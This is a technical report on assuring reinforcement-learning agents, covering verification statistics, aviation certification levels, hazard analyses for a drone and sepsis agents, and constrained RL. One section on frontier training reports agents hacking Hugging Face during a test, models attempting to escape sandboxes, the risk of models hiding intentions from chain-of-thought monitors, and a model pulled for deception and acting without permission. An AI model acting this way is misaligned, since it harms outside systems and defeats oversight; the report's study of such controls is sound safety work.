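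The results of the general trials and the model checking matched the developers' results, but those of the targeted trials did not. When it started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle, the vehicle reached its goal in only 57.6% of missions and spent an average of 23.48 time steps in unsafe zones. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle fails SR1 and SR2 in this situation, and they advise the team to return to stage 3 and reconsider all three plans.

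If the developers respond by training on more starts near the obstacle, the targeted test will no longer present unfamiliar situations. The verifiers would need to devise new hard ones, just as EASA may require a new test set after a failure in supervised learning.

The vehicle does not reach stage 6, so Imrie and colleagues only describe what the team would do there. The team would put the model into the complete delivery system and run whole missions, including the tasks before and after the drive. It would also log erroneous behaviour as sequences of states, because the cause is rarely clear from a single step. If the team used the log to trace crashes to particular actions, it might add a shield to replace those actions with safe ones.

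### Whether the numbers support the verdicts

Imrie and colleagues compare each percentage directly with its limit and report no margins of error. A standard approximation supplies them. If a fraction $\hat p$ of $n$ independent trials succeed, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. The table below gives the paper's percentages and averages, with intervals calculated for this report.

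| Trials | Reached goal (95% interval) | Average time in unsafe zones | Collisions (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal, 1,000 | 60.2% (57.2–63.2) | 15.94 | 7.56% (5.9–9.2) |
| General verification, 500 | 60.8% (56.5–65.1) | 15.51 | 5.4% (3.4–7.4) |
| Targeted verification, 250 | 57.6% (51.5–63.7) | 23.48 | 7.6% (4.3–10.9) |
| Model checking, from 5,000 | 60.4% (59.0–61.8) | 17.52 | 5.8% (5.2–6.4) |

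For SR1, the intervals are too wide to support either verdict. The internal trials are consistent with a true success rate of 58%, which would break the requirement, and the targeted trials are consistent with a rate of 62%, which would meet it. The results also do not establish that starting near the obstacle lowers the success rate, because a difference of three points between samples of 500 and 250 could easily be chance.

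More trials would help, but a better policy would help much more. If the true rate is 60.4%, it would take about 57,000 trials to push the lower end of the interval up to 60%. A policy that succeeded 65% of the time would get there in about 350. A team could therefore write the margin into the internal test plan, by requiring the lower end of the interval to clear the limit. (At the failure rates aviation demands, the number of trials becomes the main obstacle.)

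SR3 has better support. The whole interval lies below 10% in the internal trials, the general trials and the model checking. In the targeted trials that start near the obstacle, however, the upper end is 10.9%. SR3 is therefore unproven in that situation too, although Imrie and colleagues do not list it among the failures.

SR2 limits every mission to 20 steps in unsafe zones, but the team checks it against an average. If four missions in five spent 5 steps in unsafe zones and the fifth spent 60, the average would be 16, close to the reported 15.94, even though a fifth of all missions far exceeded the limit. Collisions also lower the average, because a crash ends the mission and stops the count. The developers planned to record zone time for each training episode, so including the share of missions over 20 steps in the test plan would have taken almost no extra work.

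An average can still show that SR2 was not met. If missions spent an average of 23.48 steps in the zones, some must have exceeded 20. The zone time, not the 57.6%, therefore justifies the decision to send the team back to stage 3.

The model checking provides less independent support than it appears to. The vehicle loses one unit of energy per time step whatever it does, so the energy value in each state also tracks time. If the team kept every energy value separate and estimated the probabilities by counting, combining them across the steps would just reproduce the share of the 5,000 trials that ended in each way. The 60.4% would then be the result of a larger batch of trials, not a proof. If the team grouped energy values into bands, the 60.4% would approximate that result. Imrie and colleagues say that a team must assess whether such an abstraction still captures the important parts of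 the system. They also value building one because it makes engineers think through the problem, a benefit that remains even when the numbers add little.

An assessor would also question several errors in the paper. It defines state 2 as a collision and state 3 as reaching the goal, but the property meant to check SR1 requires state 2 to have a probability of at least 0.6, and the one for SR3 requires state 3 to have a probability of at most 0.1. Taken literally, these properties require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of its missions and reach the goal in no more than 10%. The cost in the reward function also has the wrong sign. A collision rate of 7.56% over 1,000 trials would mean 75.6 collisions, so either the percentage or the number of trials is wrong.

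The reported results make sense only if the software had the labels the right way round, so these are presumably transcription errors. They do little harm in a paper, but in a certification file they would stop the assessment until the applicant produced the PRISM model and the training code. A development log should therefore contain the code that ran, with its version number, because a formula retyped for the report is not evidence of what the agent was trained on.

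AMLAS-RL has been demonstrated only once, in simulation, and the demonstration stopped when the policy failed verification. Imrie and colleagues plan another with a physical robot, the Husky, trained first in a different simulator. The existing example shows that the process can catch a bad policy, but not that a second pass through the stages produces a good one. Tests of the trained policy exposed the failure, so an assessor without access to the training history could have run the same 250 trials and got the same result. The plans and the log add a way to find out why the policy failed and where to start again, provided that they contain enough detail.

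### An agent that keeps adapting, and a case written afterwards

AMLAS-RL assumes that learning ends before the vehicle enters service, but Bragg and Habli do not assume this in *What is acceptably safe for reinforcement learning?* (2018). According to Imrie and colleagues, Bragg and Habli argue that traditional assurance relies on deterministic behaviour and is inadequate for adaptive systems that use reinforcement learning. They sketch a high-level safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of diagramming claims and their supporting evidence. The argument emphasises safe reconfiguration, fail-safe transitions and continuous monitoring, and treats assurance as continuing in operation.

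Roughly, engineers who follow "Safety-I" try to prevent things from going wrong, while those who follow "Safety-II" try to make sure that a system keeps succeeding as conditions change. Safety-II suits an agent that keeps learning, but such an agent is difficult to certify because the evidence keeps going out of date. EASA currently avoids this problem by refusing applications for such systems. AMLAS-RL instead produces a fixed policy, which can't adapt but can be tested by two teams.

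Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) instead wrote their safety case after the agent had been trained. It covers the reinforcement learning component of the Quanser QCar, a small self-driving research vehicle. According to Imrie and colleagues, the team adapted AMLAS and an earlier framework, SMIRK, and concentrated on hazard analysis, safety requirements and validation in deployment. The team applied only three of the AMLAS stages.

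The QCar case has one clear advantage over the delivery vehicle because it concerns a physical machine. It is probably also closer to what most companies will need, since many of them will have a trained agent before they have a safety engineer. But someone who writes the safety argument after training cannot change how the agent was trained. If the hazard analysis shows that the agent needed more experience near obstacles, they can only restrict where the vehicle operates, add a safeguard around it, or recommend starting the training again.

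### When the training run is the hazard

The delivery vehicle harms nobody while it learns, because all its crashes are simulated. Developers of frontier language models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, can no longer assume that training is harmless. They use reinforcement learning to train models to carry out long tasks on computers, and automated *graders* score the results. The agent works inside a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, but its commands run on real machines. If it escapes the sandbox, it can reach other people's systems.

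In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face during a test. In August, OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also held back its largest planned run while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards.

OpenAI went further on 28 September with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

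Building a safety case during training stretches the usual meaning of the term. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe *to deploy* in a given context. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a broader definition that covers a particular "training or deployment context". It also describes how a case could evolve during development. In one AISI example, an engineering team deciding whether to train a model to refuse certain requests could consult the current version of the case.

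The guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a model's later use inside or outside the company. Under them, developers should avoid rewarding the model for exploiting flaws in its tasks by reviewing the training data, by hand and with AI agents, and adjusting the graders to penalise attempts to cheat. Developers should also track whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress.

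One rule is that graders should not see the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before acting. People and programs monitor this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If a grader penalised suspicious reasoning, training might teach the model to leave its intentions out of the text while still acting on them.

To test containment, OpenAI wants developers to use intermediate versions of the model in training to attack their own sandboxes and every service the model could access. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes OpenAI's current setup. Models train without live internet access in sandboxes on virtual machines, and the cluster itself is cut off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to get out or to contact agents they should be isolated from.

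Finally, a monitoring system should detect harmful actions as they happen, alert someone on call and pause the run automatically. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI also recommends write-once storage for transcripts of what the agents did, to make it harder for them to hide their actions. AMLAS-RL has no equivalent, since the delivery vehicle could be assumed not to edit the development log.

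According to the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the guidelines list the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist as approvers. The guidelines also call for written dissents in the form of pre-mortems, in which people imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why. They cover internal audits, the ability to pause a run and roll it back, an account of the remaining risks, and investigations of incidents followed by public disclosure. By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could advance from research to internal use, and then to release. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

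All of these reviewers belong to the developer or to the foundation above it. An aircraft manufacturer also writes its own evidence, but it needs EASA to accept both the method and the result. OpenAI moved some way towards outside scrutiny on 16 November, when it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess models during training and internal use. It says this work complements its safety cases.

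Apollo's assignment comes closest to a safety argument in the York sense. It will assess four claims: that training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The first claim is about the training process and the second is about the resulting model, so the argument does not depend on either kind of evidence alone. Apollo will publish its conclusions, but OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they do not get the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

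The verifiers of the delivery vehicle tested the same weights that would go into service, but a developer who wants to continue a training run has to argue for the safety of a model that does not exist yet. The available evidence comes from earlier checkpoints and smaller runs, and it becomes a little less relevant with each update to the weights.

The argument also depends less on the model being well behaved. OpenAI says it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of the model's alignment (how reliably the model acts as people intend). A safety case for a training run can therefore accept that the model may misbehave and argue that it could not do much damage. But the developer has to show that the containment will hold as the model grows more capable during the run. Attacks by earlier checkpoints are useful evidence only if those checkpoints used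 their full capabilities, which is one reason to track whether a model detects that it is being tested.

A well-contained training run can still produce a model that should not be used. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to act without permission. A developer would need a second safety case for deployment, with different claims from the one for training.

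Most of the guidelines are measures to take and lack the numerical limits that made the York team's verdicts checkable. Thezvi thinks the guidelines would be a large improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but doubts that together they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. That would give assessors more data, since attempts should be much more common than escapes.

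On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would be whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is easy to compute and compare, but it measures capability, so developers would still have to agree on how much better their monitoring must be at each level of capability.

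## Deriving training requirements from hazards and their severity

AMLAS-RL applies the same six stages to every agent, however severe the consequences of its failure. Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024), in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*, argue instead that training requirements should increase with the harm an agent could do and the authority it has. Their tables list how much evidence an applicant should provide. Engineers need a hazard analysis to find out what could go wrong with a particular agent, and several teams have used one to change how an agent learns.

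### The Delft levels

Ribeiro and colleagues at Delft University of Technology sort applications into four levels, based on the worst foreseeable failure and whether the agent advises a person or acts alone. At Level A a failure could kill many people, and at Level B it could kill some. At Level C it could injure a few people or disrupt operations, and at Level D it only reduces safety margins, which a human operator can make up for. DO-178C uses the same letters, but its levels do not depend on autonomy. An applicant who is unsure of the level should take the higher one.

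The requirements accumulate from D up to A, so a Level B applicant must also satisfy the entries for C and D. They cover six areas. (In the third row, "agent" means the machine that the policy controls, such as an aircraft.)

| Area | Level D | Level C | Level B | Level A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Examples of success in expected cases | Examples that fairly represent the operating range | Tabular methods: analysis of every state and action. Approximate methods: use only in combinations already tested | Same as B |
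| Environment | Declaration that training fairly represented operations | Proof of a good degree of similarity | Proof of similarity; tests of the main uncertainties and disturbances | Training in real, safe operations or a high-fidelity simulator; tests of all ranges of uncertainty |
| Agent | Declaration that the simulated machine fairly represents the real one | Examples that show this | Highly faithful model; safeguards that detect unexpected performance | Training with real data from the machine; safeguards that then limit the policy's control |
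| Actions | Map from common states to actions, with no illegal actions | Analysis of action sequences as well | No moves into a temporary "bad" state | Safeguards against undesirable actions; contingency plans |
| Hazards | Declaration of robustness; tests on a fair number of cases | Extensive tests over the expected range | Safeguards against rare events | Worst-case tests; safeguards that predict hazards and catch untested states |
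| Updates | Declaration that existing functions still work | Extensive robustness tests | New certification after retraining | New certification after any change |

Much of Level D relies on the applicant's own statements. Many of the requirements added at Levels B and A are for safeguards that operate while the system is in service, so an applicant can't get the strictest approvals through good training alone.

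The algorithm row favours *tabular methods*, which store a value for every combination of state and action. An assessor can look up what such an agent will do in any state. *Approximate methods*, which include all deep reinforcement learning, replace the table with a function such as a neural network. They can handle far more states, but people can only partly explain or predict the agent's behaviour. To help explain it, an applicant can rank the inputs by their influence on the action, or plot how the action changes as the main inputs vary. Ribeiro and colleagues want applicants to justify their choice of algorithm and to use an approximate method only when the task requires it.

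The applicant also submits the policy files (including the network's weights and settings), the code and analysis of the simulated training conditions, and a measurement of the policy's response time. The reward function appears in neither the tables nor this list. The applicant would presumably submit it with the training code, but no entry requires a justification for it. This gap is surprising, because a badly chosen penalty can do as much damage as a poor simulator.

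### Keeping aircraft apart

An agent might help air traffic controllers keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart by proposing changes of heading and speed. Ribeiro and colleagues give this kind of task their highest rating for safety-criticality but the lower of their two ratings for autonomy. A mid-air collision is catastrophic, so severity alone would put the agent at Level A. The controller's power to reject a proposal might justify a lower level, but under the rule for doubtful cases the agent would stay at Level A.

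To meet the Level D requirements, the applicant declares that the simulated traffic and aircraft fairly represent real ones, and shows which instructions the agent gives in the most common encounters. None of these instructions may be illegal, such as an instruction to turn into closed airspace.

For Level C, the applicant has to prove that simulated flights resemble real ones, perhaps by replaying recorded flights in the simulator and comparing positions. The examples now have to cover the operating range, including head-on, crossing and overtaking traffic. The applicant also analyses sequences of instructions, because a turn that resolves one conflict may create another five minutes later.

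For Level B, the applicant tests disturbances such as wind and slow pilot responses, and adds a safeguard that detects when an aircraft does not turn as expected. The agent may no longer pass through a temporary "bad" state, for example by briefly letting two aircraft come within 4 miles of each other to untangle a group of five. The response-time measurement also matters here because two jets flying head-on at 450 knots each close a quarter of a mile every second, so a ten-second delay uses up half of the required separation.

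At Level A, training must use real data from the aircraft, and tests must cover every range of uncertainty. Safeguards must predict dangerous situations and detect traffic outside the tested range, with a plan for what happens next.

The preferred tabular methods become impractical with only a few aircraft. Suppose the agent receives its own aircraft's speed, plus the relative position in three dimensions, heading and speed of every other aircraft. If the designers divide each quantity into ten intervals, one other aircraft gives six quantities and a million states, which a computer can check one by one. Two others give 100 billion states, and three give $10^{16}$. For a busy sector the designers would need a neural network, and at Level B they may use one only for combinations of states and actions that they have tested. The same traffic will hardly ever recur exactly, so someone has to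 decide how closely a situation must match a tested one to count as tested, and the framework contains no rule for this.

The Level B entry for the environment also repeats the requirement to analyze all states and actions fully, this time without an exception for approximate methods. Taken literally, this would bar neural networks from Level B, although the algorithm entry allows them. This is probably a copying error, but an applicant would need to know whether it is.

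If the provider later retrains the agent to handle a new type of aircraft, weights can shift throughout the network, so the agent may respond differently to traffic that it used to handle well. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat the retrained policy as a new model, which the provider must have certified again. Level A allows no exceptions, but at Level B the provider may certify an extension to new situations itself after showing that the old behaviour is unchanged.

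Ribeiro and colleagues call their framework an initial one, and had not tried it on any product when they published it. They planned to apply it to aviation systems in the last stage of development to find out which requirements applicants struggle to meet. They also want to develop it with regulators and add benchmarks for simulators. Benchmarks would help a lot, because the tables give no numerical threshold between a "fair" representation and a "good" one. The strictest entries may be the last to be tried, since EASA will not at first accept even supervised learning at its own Levels A and B.

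### From unsafe actions to changes in training

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is Nancy Leveson's method for finding hazards. It treats accidents as failures of control rather than as chains of broken parts. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) illustrates it with a spacecraft about to land. The legs vibrate as they deploy, and the computer receives a touchdown signal while the craft is still in the air. The computer then switches off the thrusters and the craft crashes, which can happen without any part breaking.

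The analysts first list the *losses* they want to prevent and the *hazards*, which are system states that would lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. They then draw the control structure, which shows the commands each controller gives and the feedback it gets.

They then look for *unsafe control actions*. For every command, they ask whether a hazard could follow if the controller fails to give it, gives it in the wrong situation, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Finally, they work out *loss scenarios*, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur. For the lander, the unsafe control action is switching off the thrusters in the air, and in the loss scenario the vibrating legs cause a false touchdown signal.

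Engineers can begin STPA early enough to influence a design, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). This is harder with a reinforcement learning policy, because it is a single network that maps sensor readings to actions, with no separate modules for analysts to diagram.

*Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025) adapts STPA as part of a seven-step process funded by the US Army. The developers set requirements, choose an algorithm and simulator, write the reward and cost functions with the safety requirements, train the agent, evaluate it, approve it, and integrate it into the product. They repeat the steps for each candidate algorithm and add new requirements based on experience in use.

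The adapted analysis, RL-STPA, divides the mission into phases instead of dividing the controller. The developers train the agent on the whole task and then test it separately on each phase. They look for unsafe actions in the recorded runs, change the training to prevent them, and test again. The analysis therefore needs a trained agent to start from, and the developers use the first training run partly to discover requirements for the second.

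### A drone in the wind

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens et al., 2026) demonstrates the method on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. The losses are harm to a person, damage to property, damage to the drone and a failed mission. The hazards are coming within 0.25 metres of an obstacle, failing to reach the target and failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre.

After 20 million time steps of training, the team split the mission into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing, and published results for obstacle avoidance. In this test, the drone starts at a fixed distance from a tree and has to reach the same distance on the far side. Its policy has no "avoid obstacle" command, so the analysts have to infer from the flight path whether the drone failed to avoid the tree, dodged when nothing was there, reacted too late or turned too weakly.

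They then changed the flight conditions and repeated the test. Their method provides for noisy sensors, delayed readings, slow motors and fog, but the published results cover only wind and a different obstacle. Each condition had 20 runs.

| Obstacle | Wind | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| One tree | None | 100% |
| One tree | 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| One tree | 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| One tree | 9 m/s | 55% |
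| One tree | 18 m/s | 40% |
| Three trees | None | 90% |

With so few runs, the percentages are imprecise. Twenty successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true failure rate as high as about one in seven, and the confidence interval around 55% runs from roughly 33% to 77%. The drop from 100% to 55% is far too large to be chance, but the further drop to 40% could be.

The team's two accounts conflict. In the 2025 slides, Senczyszyn and colleagues report the 55% for heavy wind and say that the drone kept its minimum separation in the baseline runs. In the 2026 paper, they report 55% for medium wind and say that the drone breached the 0.25-metre minimum even with one tree and no wind. The 100% is therefore the share of flights that got past the tree, including any that came too close to it.

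The test results undermine Senczyszyn and colleagues' conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its original training, with winds of up to 4.5 m/s. The drone broke their own constraint, to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, even in the easiest condition they tested. It also failed one run in 20 at the top of the approved wind range. They seem to have judged safety by whether the drone completed its task.

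The analysts traced most of the failures to avoidance manoeuvres of the wrong strength, too weak in some cases and too strong in others, and decided that training had included too little wind. They responded with *curriculum learning*, in which developers arrange the training conditions in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. After the original training, the drone would practise for 3 million time steps at each wind level. They also changed the reward function to penalise flying too close to an obstacle. For scoring test flights, they had already used the penalty

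$$-5\,\frac{d_{\min}-d}{d_{\min}}$$

where $d$ is the measured distance to the obstacle and $d_{\min}$ is the required minimum. With a minimum of 0.25 metres, a drone 0.20 metres from the tree scores −1, and one that touches it scores −5. (The formula presumably applies only inside the minimum, since outside it the penalty would turn into a bonus.)

In the slides, Senczyszyn and colleagues report that adding wind to the curriculum raised the success rate from 55% to 95%. They do not say how many runs the 95% is based on, and the 2026 paper omits the retraining results for lack of space. If they again used 20 runs, the increase from 11 successes to 19 would be a real improvement. Nobody has published whether the retrained drone also kept its distance, the constraint it had broken from the start.

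### Sudden changes of dose

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with fluids and with vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) starts from an existing agent that learned to recommend doses of both from hospital records instead of a simulator. In the paper's workflow, a doctor chooses a dose, sees the agent's recommendation, and then makes the final decision.

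Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine learning engineers analysed this workflow with SHARD, a method related to the HAZOP study that produced the delivery vehicle's limits. For each step, they considered what would happen if someone omitted it or did it unnecessarily, late or incorrectly. One of the six hazards they found was a sudden change between two consecutive vasopressor doses, which can make blood pressure fall sharply or disturb the heart's rhythm.

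They listed 19 possible causes, including a kinked tube and another patient's test results. Five concerned the design and training of the model: its inputs, reward function, cost function (here, the loss function), settings and training data. They wrote a requirement for each of these five, under a general requirement that sudden changes in the recommended dose should be close to clinicians' practice.

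The original policy did not meet the requirement. The agent recommended at least one jump in vasopressor dose of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute for 35% of the 2,160 test patients, while the doctors had made such a jump for 3% of them. A jump of that size is roughly the difference between no vasopressor and the highest dose the agent could choose.

Jia and colleagues changed the model in two ways. They added an input for the relative change in dose since the previous step (and dropped the one for the time step). The delivery vehicle, which lacked a step counter, needed the same kind of repair. They also added a term to the loss:

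$$\lambda \max\left(|\Delta v| - 0.75,\; 0\right)$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the recommended dose minus the previous one, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. After retraining, the share of patients with a large jump fell from 35% to 8%.

That is a big improvement for a small change in design, but it's hard to say what caused it. As printed, the new term uses the network's estimates only to identify the dose with the highest value. A tiny adjustment to the weights usually doesn't change which dose that is, so the term would provide no gradient for training. The code may handle this differently. The team also made both changes at once, so the new input could account for most of the gain. The conclusion that 8% meets the general requirement is also a judgement call, since 8% is nearly three times the doctors' rate and the requirement does not define "close".

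Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied a similar approach to another sepsis agent, the AI Clinician. They defined four hazardous decisions, such as giving almost no treatment to a patient with low blood pressure, and subtracted 30 points of reward for each one, a number they found by trial and error. Out of 984,269 recorded decision points, the doctors made a hazardous decision at 21,489, the original agent would have done so at 20,079, and the retrained agent at 18,929. Retraining removed about 6% of the original agent's hazardous recommendations, a much weaker effect than in the earlier study.

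### Fixing a failure or fitting the test

An agent trained on the failures the analysts found may have learned to handle only those failures. The drone's new curriculum used the same wind levels as the test, so a 95% success rate would show that the drone had learned to fly in those winds. That is what the developers wanted if the drone will face the same winds in service, but it is weak evidence that the drone can handle gusts, or a clump of trees on a windy day.

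The sepsis penalty has a loophole. The typical values of the five vasopressor doses are 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. A jump from 0.04 to 0.786 is a change of 0.746, just under the threshold of 0.75. A retrained agent that made this jump would escape the penalty and count as safe in the results, though the effect on the patient would be nearly the same as that of a jump from zero. Jia and colleagues report all changes up to 0.75 as a single group, so their figures don't show whether this happened. They also tested the modified policy on the same patients whose results had prompted the modification. Festor and colleagues went further and counted the hazardous decisions in the training data.

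RL-STPA addresses this problem through iteration. After every change, the developers return to the division into phases and look for unsafe actions again, stopping only when the agent meets the safety criteria. This works if the new tests differ from the old ones. For the drone, the developers could try wind speeds that the curriculum skipped and repeat the calm-weather runs to check that the agent has kept its earlier skill. A secret test plan, as in AMLAS-RL, would also help.

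### Hazards that nobody listed

Penalties and practice can only address the hazards on the list. The first loss on the drone's list is the death or injury of a person, but the separation hazard covers only environmental obstacles and other aircraft. Read strictly, it omits a person standing under the trees. The sepsis study left out the possibility of an agent giving vasopressors too early, which was reasonable because doctors were still researching whether earlier treatment helps.

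Senczyszyn and colleagues concede that their method cannot guarantee to find every loss scenario and that perturbation tests may miss rare cases. They hope to add formal verification in critical regions and to direct tests towards the riskiest conditions. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way of writing loss scenarios, partly so that reviewers can check them for gaps. A reviewer could then notice that a listed unsafe action has no scenario for delayed feedback, but a hazard missing from the analysis would be harder to spot.

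Festor and colleagues accept that their four scenarios may look arbitrary and that many more hazards remain, but reply that expert clinicians refined the choice over several rounds and that developers can add scenarios later. Some scenarios may also treat reasonable care as a hazard. Doctors gave little or no treatment in 54% of the low blood pressure cases that the study counted. The patients were often otherwise fairly well, and some of the doctors probably had good reasons. An agent penalized for copying those doctors may learn to overtreat. The retrained AI Clinician recommended more low-dose vasopressors, and the records can't show whether the patients would have benefited.

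Accounting for new hazards also becomes expensive once a product is in service. Under the Delft rules, an operator that retrains a Level A or B policy to handle a newly discovered hazard must certify the result as a new model. It would often be cheaper to keep the old policy and restrict its use, for example by grounding the drone whenever the wind exceeds a set speed.

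## Writing safety limits into the learning objective

The delivery vehicle's designers had to choose a collision penalty and hope that it would keep the vehicle within its limit of one collision in ten missions. They could instead give the learning algorithm the limit itself, so that it looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that meet it.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) defend this approach for deep learning in general in *Position*. They accept penalties as a way to express preferences, but they want developers to state a non-negotiable requirement as a constraint and then choose a training method built to satisfy it.

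### Reward, cost and limit

A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a cost function and a limit $d$ to the usual learning task. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define the expected return $J$ and the expected cumulative cost $J_C$ of a policy $\pi$ in the same way:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big], \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C_t\Big]$$

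The task is then

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

and there may be several costs, each with its own limit.

For the delivery vehicle, let $C_t$ be 1 on the step when it hits the obstacle and 0 on every other step. A collision ends the mission, so a mission's total undiscounted cost is either 0 or 1, and the expected value of that total is the probability of a collision. Setting $d = 0.1$ gives SR3, the vehicle's collision requirement.

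With discounting, the constraint no longer matches the safety requirement. Suppose the engineers assign a cost of 1 to each step in an unsafe zone and set $d = 20$ to capture SR2, which allows at most 20 such steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a vehicle that spends the last 100 of its 250 steps in the zones breaks SR2, but its discounted cost is about 14, well within the limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives the cost its own discount factor, which the engineers could set to 1 for missions of limited length.

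### A penalty that adjusts itself

Most methods for solving the constrained task start by combining the return and the cost into one expression, the *Lagrangian*:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The number $\lambda$ is the *multiplier*. It can be thought of as chosen by an opponent who sees the policy and tries to make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy is within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, and $L$ equals the return. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can raise $\lambda$ without bound and drive $L$ towards minus infinity. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest return within the limit. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual way of finding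 this policy, which alternates between two steps.

The **policy step** holds $\lambda$ fixed. Since $\lambda d$ is then constant, the algorithm only has to maximise $J(\pi) - \lambda J_C(\pi)$. If reward and cost have the same discount factor, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $R_t - \lambda C_t$.

**Multiplier step.** Hold the policy fixed, measure its cost, and update

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

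where $\alpha$ is a step size. The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy has room to spare.

The agent still trains on a penalised reward, but the algorithm sets the penalty's weight. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a fixed penalty is the special case with $\alpha = 0$.

### Two routes

Suppose a vehicle can take one of two routes. The fast route gives a reward of 10 and has a 20% risk of collision, while the slow route gives a reward of 6 and has a 2% risk. The limit on collision risk is 10%.

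If the vehicle takes the fast route in a fraction $p$ of its missions, it earns $6 + 4p$ on average and collides with probability $0.02 + 0.18p$. Staying within the limit requires $p$ to be at most $0.08/0.18$, or about 44%. The optimal policy takes the fast route that often and earns about 7.8.

With a multiplier of $\lambda$, the fast route scores $10 - 0.2\lambda$ and the slow route $6 - 0.02\lambda$. The vehicle will mix them only if the scores are equal, which happens at $\lambda = 4/0.18$, or about 22. Both routes then score 5.6. Adding back $\lambda d$, about 2.2, gives 7.8 again, so the penalised problem and the constrained problem have the same optimal value. Mathematicians call this a zero duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) cites it as the reason the Lagrangian method converges to the optimal policy, given unlimited data. But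 the example suggests that the right multiplier gives the optimal value without determining the policy, because every mix of the two routes, including always taking the fast one, scores the same at that multiplier.

The 10% limit holds only on average. Almost half of the missions run at a 20% risk, twice the limit, and the rest run at 2%. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the requirement's author meant by "at most one mission in ten". An operator counting damaged vehicles over a year may accept it, but a person who has to stand beside the fast route probably won't.

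Another problem is that the policy in place when training stops may not behave like the average over training. Suppose each policy step finds the best route for the current multiplier, and $\alpha = 10$. The vehicle starts on the fast route, and $\lambda$ rises by 1 per round until it passes 22.2. The vehicle then switches to the slow route, $\lambda$ falls by 0.8 per round, and the vehicle soon switches back. Over many rounds it takes the fast route 44% of the time, as it should, but in any single round the policy is either all fast or all slow. The developers have to freeze one of these policies, which will crash in 20% of missions if it is the fast one and 2% if it is the slow one.

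Real algorithms change the policy gradually, but they have a similar problem. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reported that the multiplier oscillates and overshoots, which leads to violations during training. Stooke and colleagues damped the oscillation with a PID controller, a standard device in control engineering that also reacts to the current size of the violation and how quickly it is changing.

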